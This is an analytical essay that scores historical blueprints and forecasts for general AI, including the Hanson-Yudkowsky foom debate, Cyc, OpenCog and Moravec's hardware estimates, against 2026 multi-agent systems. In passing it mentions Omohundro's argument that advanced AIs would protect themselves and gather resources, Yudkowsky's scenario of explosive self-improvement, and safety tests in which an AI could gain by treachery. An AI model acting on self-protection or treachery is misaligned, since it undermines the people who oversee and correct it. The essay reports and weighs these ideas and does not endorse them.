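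Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model, from January 2026, to lead a team of up to 100 subagents. The developers used reinforcement learning to train it when to use subagents, while keeping the subagents' own weights fixed. At first the lead model tended to do all the work itself, so they added a reward for working in parallel and phased it out during training. On the web-search test, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with a team. But a single agent that managed its context better reached 74.9%, so most of the gain didn't require a team. The clearer benefit was speed, as the team finished some tasks up to 4.5 times faster.

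Coordination between agents fails in fairly ordinary ways. Early versions of Anthropic's lead agent started 50 subagents for simple questions. When its instructions were vague, two subagents investigated the same supply chains while another studied a chip shortage from years earlier. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, read the records of several multi-agent systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. The largest group came from the system's design, such as unclear roles. Roughly a third arose between agents, as when one ignored another's findings or withheld information the other needed. The rest came from poor checking of the result.

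Anthropic has run its biggest teams on large software projects. Such projects suit this way of working better than most planning problems do, because engineers have long divided code into parts that people can change and test separately.

### Copies and specialists

Nearly all of these teams consist of copies of one model or closely related models from the same company. The members have different instructions, tools and notes, but any of them could do another's job. The people who predicted teams of copies were therefore right, while the prediction that general ability would come from a market of distinct specialists was mostly wrong. Separate systems are still used for work such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and a company like Cursor can sell a model trained for coding, but general models became broadly capable without them.

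The difference affects how well agents can check one another. Drexler valued a variety of systems partly because independent reviewers catch different mistakes. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors independently, only 0.1% of errors get past all three, but if they are copies with the same blind spot, the full 10% can. For this reason, participants in the 2023 discussion suggested that models from different developers should check each other. That should help, but probably less than the calculation implies, because the developers train their models on much of the same text.

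## What became of the designs that did not start from language models?

None of the designs that started from something other than a language model has produced a general AI. Engineers later reused parts of several of them, usually by attaching those parts to a language model. Three of the designs came up in the long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which is the best single record for scoring them because both men took definite positions on the same questions. They argued on a shared blog in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts and a transcript. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for a leap in one machine's ability, within weeks or hours, that leaves everyone else far behind.

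Hanson wrote that scoring forecasts requires a probability for each item and a second forecast of the same things. He was commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Disappointment in the Future*, about old predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In their own debate, Yudkowsky and Hanson made forecasts about the same things but rarely gave probabilities. A blogger called 1a3orn scored the debate anyway in 2023, in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the review from which the surprise test comes. 1a3orn gave two of the five fairly clear calls to Yudkowsky and three to Hanson.

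### The three routes they argued about

Seed AI was Yudkowsky's own project. People improve their tools but can't rewrite their brains, and he expected a program that could rewrite itself to improve much faster. He compared the difference to interest. An investor who puts $100,000 into a bond at 4% and spends the interest collects $100,000 over 25 years, while one who reinvests it gains about $167,000. In symbols, steady work from outside gives *y* = *m* × *t*, but when the system's own ability *y* does the work,

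d*y*/d*t* = *m* × *y*,

which is exponential growth. One round of self-improvement isn't enough. As Yudkowsky pointed out in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post from the debate, a compiler (a program that translates source code for a machine) can optimise its own code, but it speeds itself up once and then finds nothing more to do.

Yudkowsky also compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each improvement leads to *k* others. If *k* is 0.9, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, including the first, and the process dies out. If *k* is 1.1, the fiftieth round alone produces 117 improvements, and each later round produces more. He therefore argued in *Recursive Self-Improvement* that a process that improves itself should either stall or explode, and would almost never advance at a human pace. He pictured a small team writing the first such program in a basement,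 using perhaps ten insights that the field still lacked.

Cyc's staff wrote facts by hand as logical statements, so that "Bob works as an engineer" became a link of the type *works-as* between *Bob* and *engineer*. A separate program, the inference engine, chained these statements into proofs. Cyc's founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, and concluded from it that machines learn slowly because they know so little. He therefore wanted people to enter knowledge until Cyc could read and learn for itself.

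Whole-brain emulation needs no theory of intelligence. Technicians would slice and scan a preserved brain, software would trace its wiring, and a computer would run a model of every neuron. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first, and his post *Emulations Go Foom* (2008) describes them as the most likely cause of a sudden takeoff.

### Cyc and the emulations

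Hanson found Lenat's reasoning plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky thought nearly all of that knowledge was fake. His test was to replace every English name in a program with a random symbol and see what the program could still do. A chess computer would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would turn out to contain no knowledge of the real world.

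1a3orn judges that Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, and nothing since 2023 has weakened that judgment. No leading system imports Cyc's database. But Yudkowsky's test would have misled anyone who applied it to language models, which also work with arbitrary symbols. Software turns each token into a number before the network receives it, and developers could shuffle those numbers before training and get much the same model. The network learns what the symbols stand for from how people use them in trillions of words of text.

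Cyc had far too few statements for that, and people had to write each one in a rigid form. 1a3orn reports that the company behind it claimed 25 million axioms. If each were equivalent to ten tokens of ordinary text, the database would contain 250 million tokens. DeepSeek pretrained its largest 2026 model on about 130,000 times as many.

Hanson's reply to the test was better than his opinion of Cyc. He wrote that replacing words with random symbols would ruin a person's conversation too, and that answering encyclopedia questions might be the best weak ability to develop first, though he added that nobody knew. Most people did first use general AI to answer questions.

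The other point 1a3orn gives Yudkowsky is that AI came before emulations, though 1a3orn counts this as weak evidence because both men said they were very uncertain about dates. Emulation has since fallen further behind AI. In October 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has around 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of how the connections behave and change.

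Nobody can yet emulate a human brain, probably less for lack of computing power than because nobody has a detailed enough scan of one or knows which details matter. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that a fairly simple model of every neuron would take 10¹⁸ operations a second, a speed supercomputers reached in 2022. A more detailed electrical model would take 10²².

### What Hanson foresaw about the industry

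Hanson's best predictions came from ordinary economics. He wrote that new technologies first appear in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then settle on one that later seems obvious. He expected AI to do the same, which would make it easier for projects to share their work. Yudkowsky thought the AI projects of 2008 had designs so different that they could hardly exchange anything. In the 2011 debate he compared them to separate species, whose members share genes only with each other.

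By 2023 nearly the whole field used neural networks, and most of it used transformers. 1a3orn therefore sides with Hanson on two predictions, that AIs would exchange what they had learned and that an improvement in one project would help the others. The second is clearly correct. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text, and open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

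It is less clear whether AIs can share the concepts they learn. Yudkowsky gave the example of two AIs that each see an apple for the first time and form their own concept of it. He argued that even if the two have the same design, their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language". 1a3orn answers that engineers can attach a vision network to a language model, reuse one network's internal representations for another task, or average the weights of two related image models and get a sensible mixture.

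Averaging networks' weights usually works only when the networks were trained from the same starting network. DeepSeek's method of training one model to imitate several specialists is more flexible, but those specialists also began as copies of one network. Rival companies mostly train each new base model from scratch on much the same public text. Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect this when he wrote that cheaper computing would make it easier to share data and repeat the learning. For Hanson, a score of "partial" is fairer here than the clear win 1a3orn gave him.

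### The mind on a desktop computer

1a3orn's fifth call, on computing power, is the most important for the comparison with 2026. Yudkowsky called Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, a red herring for forecasting AI. In December 2008 he guessed that a mind about as capable as a person's could run on a desktop computer of that year, or maybe even one from 1996, because he thought evolution had not designed the brain very cleverly and neurons are extremely slow. He added that he had "no real numbers behind it".

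A good desktop computer in 2008 performed roughly 5 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, which would have taken that desktop about six million years. Running the trained model takes much less computation. At two operations per active parameter, each token needs about 10¹¹ operations, or about two seconds on the desktop. Memory would be the bigger problem, because the model's 1.6 trillion parameters fill 800 gigabytes even at half a byte each, and the desktop had perhaps four gigabytes.

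The estimate of the smallest computer that could run a mind is still open, because it assumes the best possible program and nobody knows what that program is. But Yudkowsky also used it to argue that people would not need great computing power to build the first mind, and he was wrong about that. Hanson wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when cheaper hardware lets people apply old methods "more vigorously". That describes 2012 well, when AlexNet's developers used graphics chips to train a much larger neural network than had been practical before.

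Kaplan said in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. This is a reason to reconsider Yudkowsky's claim that algorithms contribute more than hardware, especially since outside estimates suggest that the two now contribute about equally, and algorithms may be ahead. The broader idea that a small team in a basement could build general AI gains no support, because every leading model still takes an enormous amount of computing.

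The kind of algorithmic progress matters as well. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the known improvements separately. The improvements helped small models far less than the usual estimates implied. Most of the total gain came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over older networks grows with the amount of compute, so a team with one desktop would have gained little from the switch. 1a3orn also cites Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things. Hanson had predicted progress by many small refinements, while Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights. Someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would be more surprised that the companies found the algorithms in data centres than by Kaplan's statement.

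### What Yudkowsky said would count against him

During the debate, Yudkowsky listed the outcomes his theory allowed. In one, programmers with only partial insight build a mind that performs many tasks well but can't rewrite itself. It improves fairly smoothly because researchers keep working on it, and it already uses huge amounts of hardware. He thought this outcome less likely than the alternatives and wrote that it would count against him "to some degree".

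Seed AI was a wrong prediction of where general ability would come from, because no model became general by rewriting itself. Models now write code and training examples for their successors, which is a form of feedback, but people still organise the training. Yudkowsky later conceded that systems had become far more capable without the self-improvement he had once thought necessary.

His theory of what happens next remains open. He ruled out a mind that improves steadily past the smartest people without ever causing an intelligence explosion. No one can check that until machines have spent some time doing AI research better than the best human researchers.

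### AlphaGo Zero and human knowledge

1a3orn left two further disputes undecided. One was about how much of humanity's accumulated knowledge an AI needs. Hanson thought it would need a great deal, while Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could quickly rediscover most of it.

When AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that it was evidence for his side. The program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and become superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It was also simpler than its predecessor, using one network instead of two. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any program rewriting itself. Yudkowsky added that he would have lost money betting against progress that fast.

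Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without human knowledge. He argued that computers also sort lists better than people do, and that one more such tool showed little about machines that could do most of the work in an economy. 1a3orn accepts AlphaGo Zero as some evidence for Yudkowsky but cites the later StarCraft II and Dota 2 programs as counterevidence, writing that both needed human data to get started. This is wrong about Dota 2, because OpenAI trained that program from random weights through self-play, although people designed its detailed rewards.

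GPT-4 was a better example, since OpenAI trained it on a large share of everything people have written. The evidence since then also favours Hanson. Nobody has made a comparably general system without first training it on human text, and even DeepSeek's experiment with pure reinforcement learning started from a network trained that way.

Hanson was wrong about how AI would acquire knowledge. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design, yet language models are general networks pretrained on largely unstructured text. In 2011 Yudkowsky imagined something that sounds closer, an AI that would absorb whatever it found useful on the internet, but he expected it to be intelligent before it began reading.

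### Whether Yudkowsky predicted simple networks

The other undecided dispute is over simplicity. Yudkowsky has since argued that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own position was, because systems like GPT-3 have simpler designs than he had described to Hanson and generalise more widely. He remembered telling Hanson that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet can still design cars.

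1a3orn searched the text of the debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find that argument. Yudkowsky did make a related argument, that an AI able to do biology research as well as a person would need a whole mind behind it and so could learn many other jobs, just as an economy able to make toasters could also make dishwashers. 1a3orn classes this as a claim about breadth, not simplicity, and thought in 2023 that the evidence wasn't in yet. By late 2026 most of the evidence was in, and Yudkowsky's claim about breadth should count as correct, because the agents that write software well are general models or models that developers specialised after broad pretraining.

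Yudkowsky deserves less credit for anticipating that a simple approach would work. In a December 2008 post, he recounted being asked whether he was using neural networks and answering, "I think emphatically not." The same post lists five ways in which people hoped to build an AI without understanding intelligence. The first, which comes closest to what companies did, was to buy as much computing power as a brain has and run the best available neural network on it. Yudkowsky granted that two of the others, copying a brain and simulating evolution, would work eventually, but he did not say the same of the first.

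| Claim from the debate | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: general ability will come from a program that rewrites itself | Miss | People trained large networks instead |
| Hanson: serious AI projects will import Cyc's knowledge | Miss | They train on ordinary text |
| Yudkowsky: AI will come before emulations | Hit | No one has emulated a human brain |
| Hanson: designs will converge | Hit | Nearly all leading models are transformers or close relatives |
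| Hanson: AIs will easily exchange what they have learned | Partial | It works best between relatives |
| Hanson: improvements will spread between projects | Hit | Rivals catch up within months |
| Yudkowsky: building the first general AI will not take great computing power | Miss | Every leading developer uses a great deal |
| Yudkowsky: algorithms matter more than hardware | Partial | Recent estimates put the two roughly level |
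| Hanson: AI will need a large stock of human knowledge | Hit | Pretraining supplies it |
| Yudkowsky: an AI that can replace a person in one difficult job will be able to learn many | Hit | The best coding agents are general models |

By this count, Hanson is still somewhat ahead on how the industry would develop, as he was in 2023. Yudkowsky better predicted what the finished system would be like, because he expected a single broad mind while Hanson expected many specialised ones.

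### OpenCog

Ben Goertzel, who did much to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", started the open-source project OpenCog in 2008. It was a cognitive architecture, a design that has separate components for memory, reasoning, learning and motivation and specifies how they interact. Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller set out the full plan in *Engineering General Intelligence* (2014). The plan resembled the module-by-module approach that Branwen attributed to DeepMind, except that its modules did not have to imitate a brain.

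The components share one store of knowledge, a network of concepts and links with a probability and a degree of confidence on each link. A reasoning component combines the links. Suppose 20% of the animals in a town are pets and 30% are vaccinated, 80% of the pets are vaccinated, and 90% of the dogs are pets. The vaccination rate among animals that aren't pets must be (0.30 − 0.20 × 0.80) / 0.80 = 17.5%. If dogs are otherwise typical, the share of vaccinated dogs is

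0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.175 ≈ 74%.

Another component evolves small programs by changing them at random and keeping the ones that score well. Goertzel and his co-authors expected general intelligence to come from what they called cognitive synergy, in which a component that cannot make progress on a problem uses the others.

Nobody finished OpenCog, so the claim that the complete design would reach human level is still untested. The idea that general ability requires combining different learning and reasoning methods was wrong, because a single network trained by a few general methods does most of what the separate components were meant to do. Evolved programs returned in 2025, when DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions go on to the next round. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices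 of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. Language models are trained on enough code to propose plausible changes, whereas OpenCog's program search had to find useful ones by chance.

### Reward and generated worlds

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, all then connected with DeepMind, published *Reward is enough* in 2021. They argued that an agent trying to maximise a single reward in a rich environment will develop every ability it needs. For example, a squirrel that maximises food has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with rival squirrels. On this view, researchers would not need separate training goals for perception, memory, social skill or language. A powerful enough reinforcement learner could become a general AI.

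"Reward Is Enough" (2021) offered no guarantee that the agent would learn efficiently, and this proved to be its weak point. Without pretraining on text, which the paper treats as secondary, a network would earn almost no rewards to learn from. Whether reward is sufficient in principle remains an open question, since nobody has tested the claim at a scale comparable to that of language models in a rich enough world. But the paper was wrong about where the first general systems would get their breadth.

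Silver and his co-authors' doubts about text prediction have held up much better. They thought that modelling language might not be enough for the full use of language, which involves acting for a purpose and dealing with the consequences. Every leading developer now also trains its models with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. In DeepSeek's experiment, a model trained this way began checking its own work, which supports the paper's central idea that useful abilities can appear without anyone training them separately.

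In *AI-GAs* (2019), Jeff Clune, then at Uber's AI laboratory and the University of Wyoming, proposed automating more of the work with an "AI-generating algorithm". It would search for network designs and learning methods, and create the environments in which the networks learn. His precedent was evolution, which produced human intelligence without anyone understanding how intelligence works. Clune thought that either this approach or the usual one of designing the parts by hand might succeed first, so it would be unfair to score the paper as a forecast that his would win.

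His example of invented environments was POET, a program he had developed with colleagues. It creates obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers, keeps the courses that are neither too easy nor too hard, and sometimes moves a walker to another course. Some walkers trained this way found solutions that direct training on the hardest courses did not.

Environment generation is the part of Clune's plan that reappeared most clearly. For its V3.2 model, released in December 2025, DeepSeek reported generating more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for training agents. Like POET's courses, the tasks must be moderately difficult, because a model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves.

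Clune proposed a search for learning methods, but GPT-3 developed one during training on text, without anyone searching for it. Brown and colleagues described this ability, in-context learning, as a kind of meta-learning, or learning to learn. Of the three parts of Clune's plan, the search for network designs has had the least effect, because people still choose the main layout, although models increasingly help them test variations. The plan as a whole earns a partial rating, mostly for the environments.

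### Marcus's hybrid

The psychologist Gary Marcus published *The Next Decade in AI* in February 2020, three months before GPT-3. He argued that neural networks alone would stay unreliable and that robust AI needed to combine them with symbols, a large body of built-in knowledge, explicit reasoning, and internal models of the situation under discussion.

One of Marcus's examples came from his own experiments in the 1990s. He had trained a network to copy binary numbers but showed it only even ones, which always end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it failed to copy the final 1. A person grasps the rule "the output equals the input" and applies it to odd numbers too, because the rule contains a variable that can stand for any number. Marcus thought machines needed built-in operations on such variables. He found plenty of new evidence in GPT-2's output. When he prompted it with a description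 of six frogs on a log, of which two left and three joined, it gave the new total as seventeen.

Symbolic programs returned in two forms. Agents write code and run it, so an ordinary interpreter performs exact operations on variables for them. Proof checkers, which accept a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the rules, now supply training rewards. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with reinforcement learning and wrote its proofs in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth.

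Marcus argued in 2025 that models which run code had vindicated the hybrid approach. Results from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad are evidence against the stronger version of his claim. In July, OpenAI and DeepMind each reported that a language model had solved five of the six problems in ordinary prose, without a proof checker. Companies also have not built in the large stock of hand-written knowledge that Marcus recommended. His hybrid design only partly anticipated what was built. External symbolic programs make today's agents more exact and let people check some of their work, but the network writes the code, controls when it runs and interprets the output.

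## What separated the accurate forecasters from the inaccurate ones?

The table below compares eighteen blueprints with the eight features of the 2026 systems. Authors get 1 for proposing or assuming a feature, ½ for foreseeing part of it, and a dash for leaving it out or expecting something else.

| Blueprint | Date | Pretrained network | Preference training | Checkable rewards | Chain of thought | Tools | Text memory | Teams | Fixed weights | Total |
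|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat, Cyc | 1984 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Hanson, many AI tools | 2008 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Yudkowsky, seed AI | 2008 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, brain emulation | 2008 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Karnofsky, tool AI | 2012 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Goertzel and colleagues, OpenCog | 2014 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
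| Branwen, agents over tools | 2016 | – | – | ½ | ½ | 1 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Christiano and colleagues, amplification | 2018 | – | ½ | – | – | – | – | ½ | – | 1 |
| Drexler, AI services | 2019 | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | ½ | 1 | 2½ |
| Byrnes, locked text predictor | 2019 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Clune, AI-generating algorithm | 2019 | – | – | ½ | – | – | – | – | – | ½ |
| Marcus, hybrid with symbols | Feb 2020 | – | – | – | – | ½ | – | – | – | ½ |
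| Brown and colleagues, remedies for GPT-3 | May 2020 | 1 | 1 | ½ | – | – | – | – | 1 | 3½ |
| Branwen, scaling | May 2020 | 1 | – | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| Gao, planning loop | Aug 2020 | 1 | ½ | – | – | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 4½ |
| ChristianKl, self-edited notes | 2020 | 1 | ½ | – | – | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | 4½ |
| Silver and colleagues, reward | 2021 | – | – | ½ | – | – | – | – | – | ½ |
| Kokotajlo, bureaucracies | Aug 2021 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 6½ |

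The totals measure how much of the design each author described, and they weight all eight features equally. Branwen's scaling essay gets only 2, though one of those points is for the network that everything else depends on. Hanson gets 0 because his correct predictions weren't about the parts of the machine, although he foresaw the industry's development better than Yudkowsky did. Detailed texts have more chances to score, and another reader could easily score many entries half a point higher or lower.

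### A working example to look at

The twelve blueprints from before GPT-3 average 0.7 features, and the six that appeared with it or later average 3.6. This division accounts for about half of the variation in the totals. Randomly assigning the eighteen totals to the blueprints would give the later group an average at least this high about once in 580 tries.

GPT-3 already had two of the features, a pretrained network and fixed weights, so later authors could get those right just by looking at it. Without those two features, the averages are still 0.5 for the earlier group and 2.2 for the later group. Branwen's 2016 essay may belong in the later group, because the relevant passage cites work from 2021, but moving it only changes the averages across all the features to 0.6 and 3.4.

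The later authors also had fewer years to look ahead, which generally seems to help. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who forecast, about a year ahead, where AI would be at the end of 2025. On four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points, and by less than one point on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. They were much less accurate about revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year when the real figure was $30.4 billion.

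In *On being wrong about AI*, published in December 2023, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls thinking in 2014 that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He assumed that the experts had some good reason for not trying. A memory reported nine years later doesn't count as a forecast, but it does suggest that the basic idea was available before the transformer was introduced in 2017. Aaronson also asked his readers whether they had foreseen the boom in 2010. A reader called AF thought nobody could have done so before GPT-2 in 2019, or at least before the transformer, and that earlier guesses would have been about as accurate as the atomic bombs in H. G. Wells's 1914 novel. AF is probably right about the details.

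Writing later gave forecasters an advantage, but it can't explain the gaps between those who wrote in the same year. In 2021, Kokotajlo and the group led by David Silver had both had time to study GPT-3, yet Kokotajlo's total is 6½ and the group's is ½. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Silver's group was defending a general theory of intelligence and Kokotajlo was describing products year by year. In 2019, Byrnes, working in his spare time, foresaw the pretrained network, while Clune, a professional, proposed searching for designs automatically. Branwen and nostalgebraist read the GPT-3 paper in the same week of 2020 and disagreed about whether it mattered.

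### What the authors reasoned from

Kokotajlo told Collier that he made his forecasts by asking what the obvious next step would be once a technology existed. For example, when a model predicts text well, the next step is to train it to write text, which makes a chatbot. After that, engineers can have it write at length to work towards a better answer, and then have several copies call on and review one another. He thinks getting the years right was partly luck.

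Telling the forecast as a story also made him consider questions he would otherwise have missed, such as what chatbots would say about themselves. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny having feelings and that this answer wouldn't last, and he now considers the guess partly right. He also predicted that safety researchers would invent situations in which an AI could gain by treachery, and that people would argue over the confusing results. Collier says this "certainly happened a lot in 2025".

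ChristianKl reasoned similarly, starting from a game that kept a fixed passage in GPT-3's input and asking what would happen if the model could edit that passage. Gao started from two existing systems, GPT-3 and AlphaGo's search program, and the search part of the blueprint failed. Kokotajlo made a similar mistake in predicting that companies would combine language models with game-playing programs and train the result on games. This method worked better for extending one system than for predicting which two systems engineers would combine.

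It also worked better for engineering than for politics or construction, as the scenario's errors about propaganda and chip factories show. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed, noting that he had predicted no self-driving cars and no economic growth from AI by 2026.

Hanson based his predictions about the AI industry on patterns that economists had seen in many earlier technologies, such as the way competing designs converge. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) test patterns like this by asking whether they would still have appeared if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's law passes, because it's hard to think of a plausible modern history in which chips didn't keep improving. Another of Hanson's models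 treats larger brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of accelerations and uses their timing to predict the next one. It does badly on the test, because a different climate could have delayed farming and a Europe without coal could have industrialised later, so the timing looks partly accidental. That model also rests on far fewer examples than his predictions about the AI industry.

Yudkowsky argued mostly from what evolution had achieved and how slow neurons are. Such arguments are better at showing that something is possible than that it will happen. Armstrong and his co-authors draw this distinction in discussing a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that advanced AIs would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. They accept that an AI could behave this way but find it much less convincing that most AIs would, partly because many people have no such drive. Similarly,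 a program that rewrites itself may well be possible, but Yudkowsky predicted that the first general AI would be one.

They also distinguish problems that can be solved by "grind", meaning steady work and resources, from problems that require insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take. Their example of a problem whose solution nobody could schedule was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when they wrote. Branwen treated general AI mostly as a matter of grind, while Yudkowsky thought the field still needed perhaps ten insights. Researchers did need new ideas after 2020, but they found many of them by running many experiments, so the distinction is less sharp than either view implies.

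### What Moravec and Legg actually predicted

Two early forecasts have an unusually good reputation, and both were based on the growth of computing power. They are not in the table because they are mainly about dates and hardware.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started with the retina. It seems to detect edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

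1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second.

Moravec scaled up an estimate for the retina, which is about 100,000 times smaller than the brain, and concluded that matching the brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He predicted that home computers would have this much power "before 2030". Grace (2015) found that hardware prices were roughly on his projected curve, at $3 for a billion operations a second where the curve implied $1. By 2025 the fastest graphics cards for home computers reached about 10¹⁴ operations a second and cost around $2,000.

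Moravec's hardware forecast was very good, but he was wrong about who would use that much computing power first. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available, so he expected AI to arrive only once the machines were cheap. Instead, companies built it on the most expensive computers they could get. A home computer like the one he described would need about 3,000 years to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

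The same paper contains the answer to Moravec's objection. He expected big computers at a factory to learn from large training sets, and manufacturers to copy the results into huge numbers of robots. If one expensive training run can supply millions of copies, a $20 million computer is easy to justify. He also anticipated fixed weights and part of large-scale pretraining here, so the passage would score 1½ in the table, more than any listed blueprint from before 2016.

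Quoting only the 1998 paper makes his record look better than it was. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traces his earlier estimates.

| When | Power needed, operations a second | Condition | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | By 2020 or 2030 |
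| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | Before 2030 |

Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed a hundredfold and pushed his expected date back by four decades, but he still believed that inadequate hardware was holding AI back. His adviser at Stanford, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were already sufficient and that the field needed breakthroughs, or as he joked, two Newtons and three Einsteins. The two men had much the same information, and Moravec's view was the better guide to what was built.

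In a December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave 2025 as the most likely year for AI at roughly human level. The average of his distribution was 2028, and his 90% range ran from 2018 to 2036. Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg* describes this as a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. Legg later said that his distribution was log-normal, with a long tail of late dates, which would put the chance of AI by 2028 at about 57%. The Frontier Voices description therefore gets the probability nearly right but replaces "roughly human level" with a term that sounds easier to satisfy. In November 2026, the best agent still failed on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so Legg's most likely year looks slightly early, but his 90% range has not yet ended.

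The post also discusses algorithms, though it is known mainly for its argument about computing power. Legg wrote that hardware was probably no longer the main obstacle and that the question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. He expected that within ten years they would build a generative model powerful enough to do the work of the brain's cortex and combine it with reinforcement learning. In outline, that is close to a language model trained by reward. But he expected the model to come from deep belief networks, slow feature analysis and other methods that today's leading systems don't use.

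Carl Shulman, a reader who wrote about the future of AI, asked how Legg could be 90% confident in such a narrow range when informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered that cognitive science was unlikely to help much. Events so far have supported Legg's answer, but Shulman was right to question the range.

People have also gone wrong by extrapolating the same trends. In *The Scaling Exponent Hypothesis*, a set of unfinished notes from 2025, whybyfire correctly observed that forecasters had kept underestimating algorithmic progress. After adjusting for this, whybyfire gave a 60% chance that by the end of that year a system would exist that could replace an average remote software engineer and do AI research at the level of a brilliant PhD. That October, the best agent failed nearly all the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

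### Believers who built the thing

Kokotajlo names Legg among the people who were most right, and says Legg founded DeepMind because he expected general AI in the late 2020s. OpenAI similarly believed in scaling and then paid for GPT-3. In such cases the forecasters helped bring about what they predicted, so their accuracy isn't independent evidence of foresight.

The success of language models is still evidence about the technology, since belief alone cannot make a network learn. But it is weaker evidence about whether other designs could have worked, because few of them received comparable funding. No one funded a data centre for OpenCog, for example. DeepMind is a partial exception. It had conviction and a rich owner, but despite years of outstanding work on games, it did not build the first general language models.

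Conviction doesn't help forecasters much with dates either. Kokotajlo recalls that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and several people at OpenAI and Anthropic expected general AI to have arrived by early 2026. Most of the high totals in the table belong to people who built nothing. Gao, ChristianKl and Kokotajlo lacked the means to build the systems they described, so money can't explain their accuracy.

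### Experts and the burden of proof

Forecasters' commitment to their own methods does not by itself explain the low totals. Lenat, Yudkowsky, Goertzel, Clune, Marcus and Silver all proposed extensions of their own earlier work, and none scored more than ½, but Brown and colleagues did the same and scored 3½. Nearly every specialist is committed to some method, and only hindsight shows whose commitment was a bias. It is safer to conclude that a blueprint built around its author's own method provides little independent support for that method.

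Aaronson is a useful case because he had no rival design to defend. On a 2009 podcast with Yudkowsky, he said that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI, but that it might take thousands of years. He thought he was expressing extreme uncertainty. He now believes that he was treating a world without dramatic change as the default, because he demanded evidence only from people who predicted such a change.

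In his own defence, Aaronson also says that Yudkowsky expected somebody to discover a revolutionary key to AI, and nobody did. The inventor Ray Kurzweil came closer, but Aaronson thought his dates were too precise to come from any sound method. Aaronson changed his mind once he saw the evidence during the pandemic, and he took a job at OpenAI.

A reply to his post is a better example of professional knowledge misleading someone. Misha Belkin, who works on the theory of machine learning, wrote that in 2010 researchers thought they understood learning theory reasonably well, and that it implied such progress was impossible with any foreseeable method. He now thinks they greatly overestimated their understanding. An outsider who had never learned the theory would have had one less reason to dismiss the idea.

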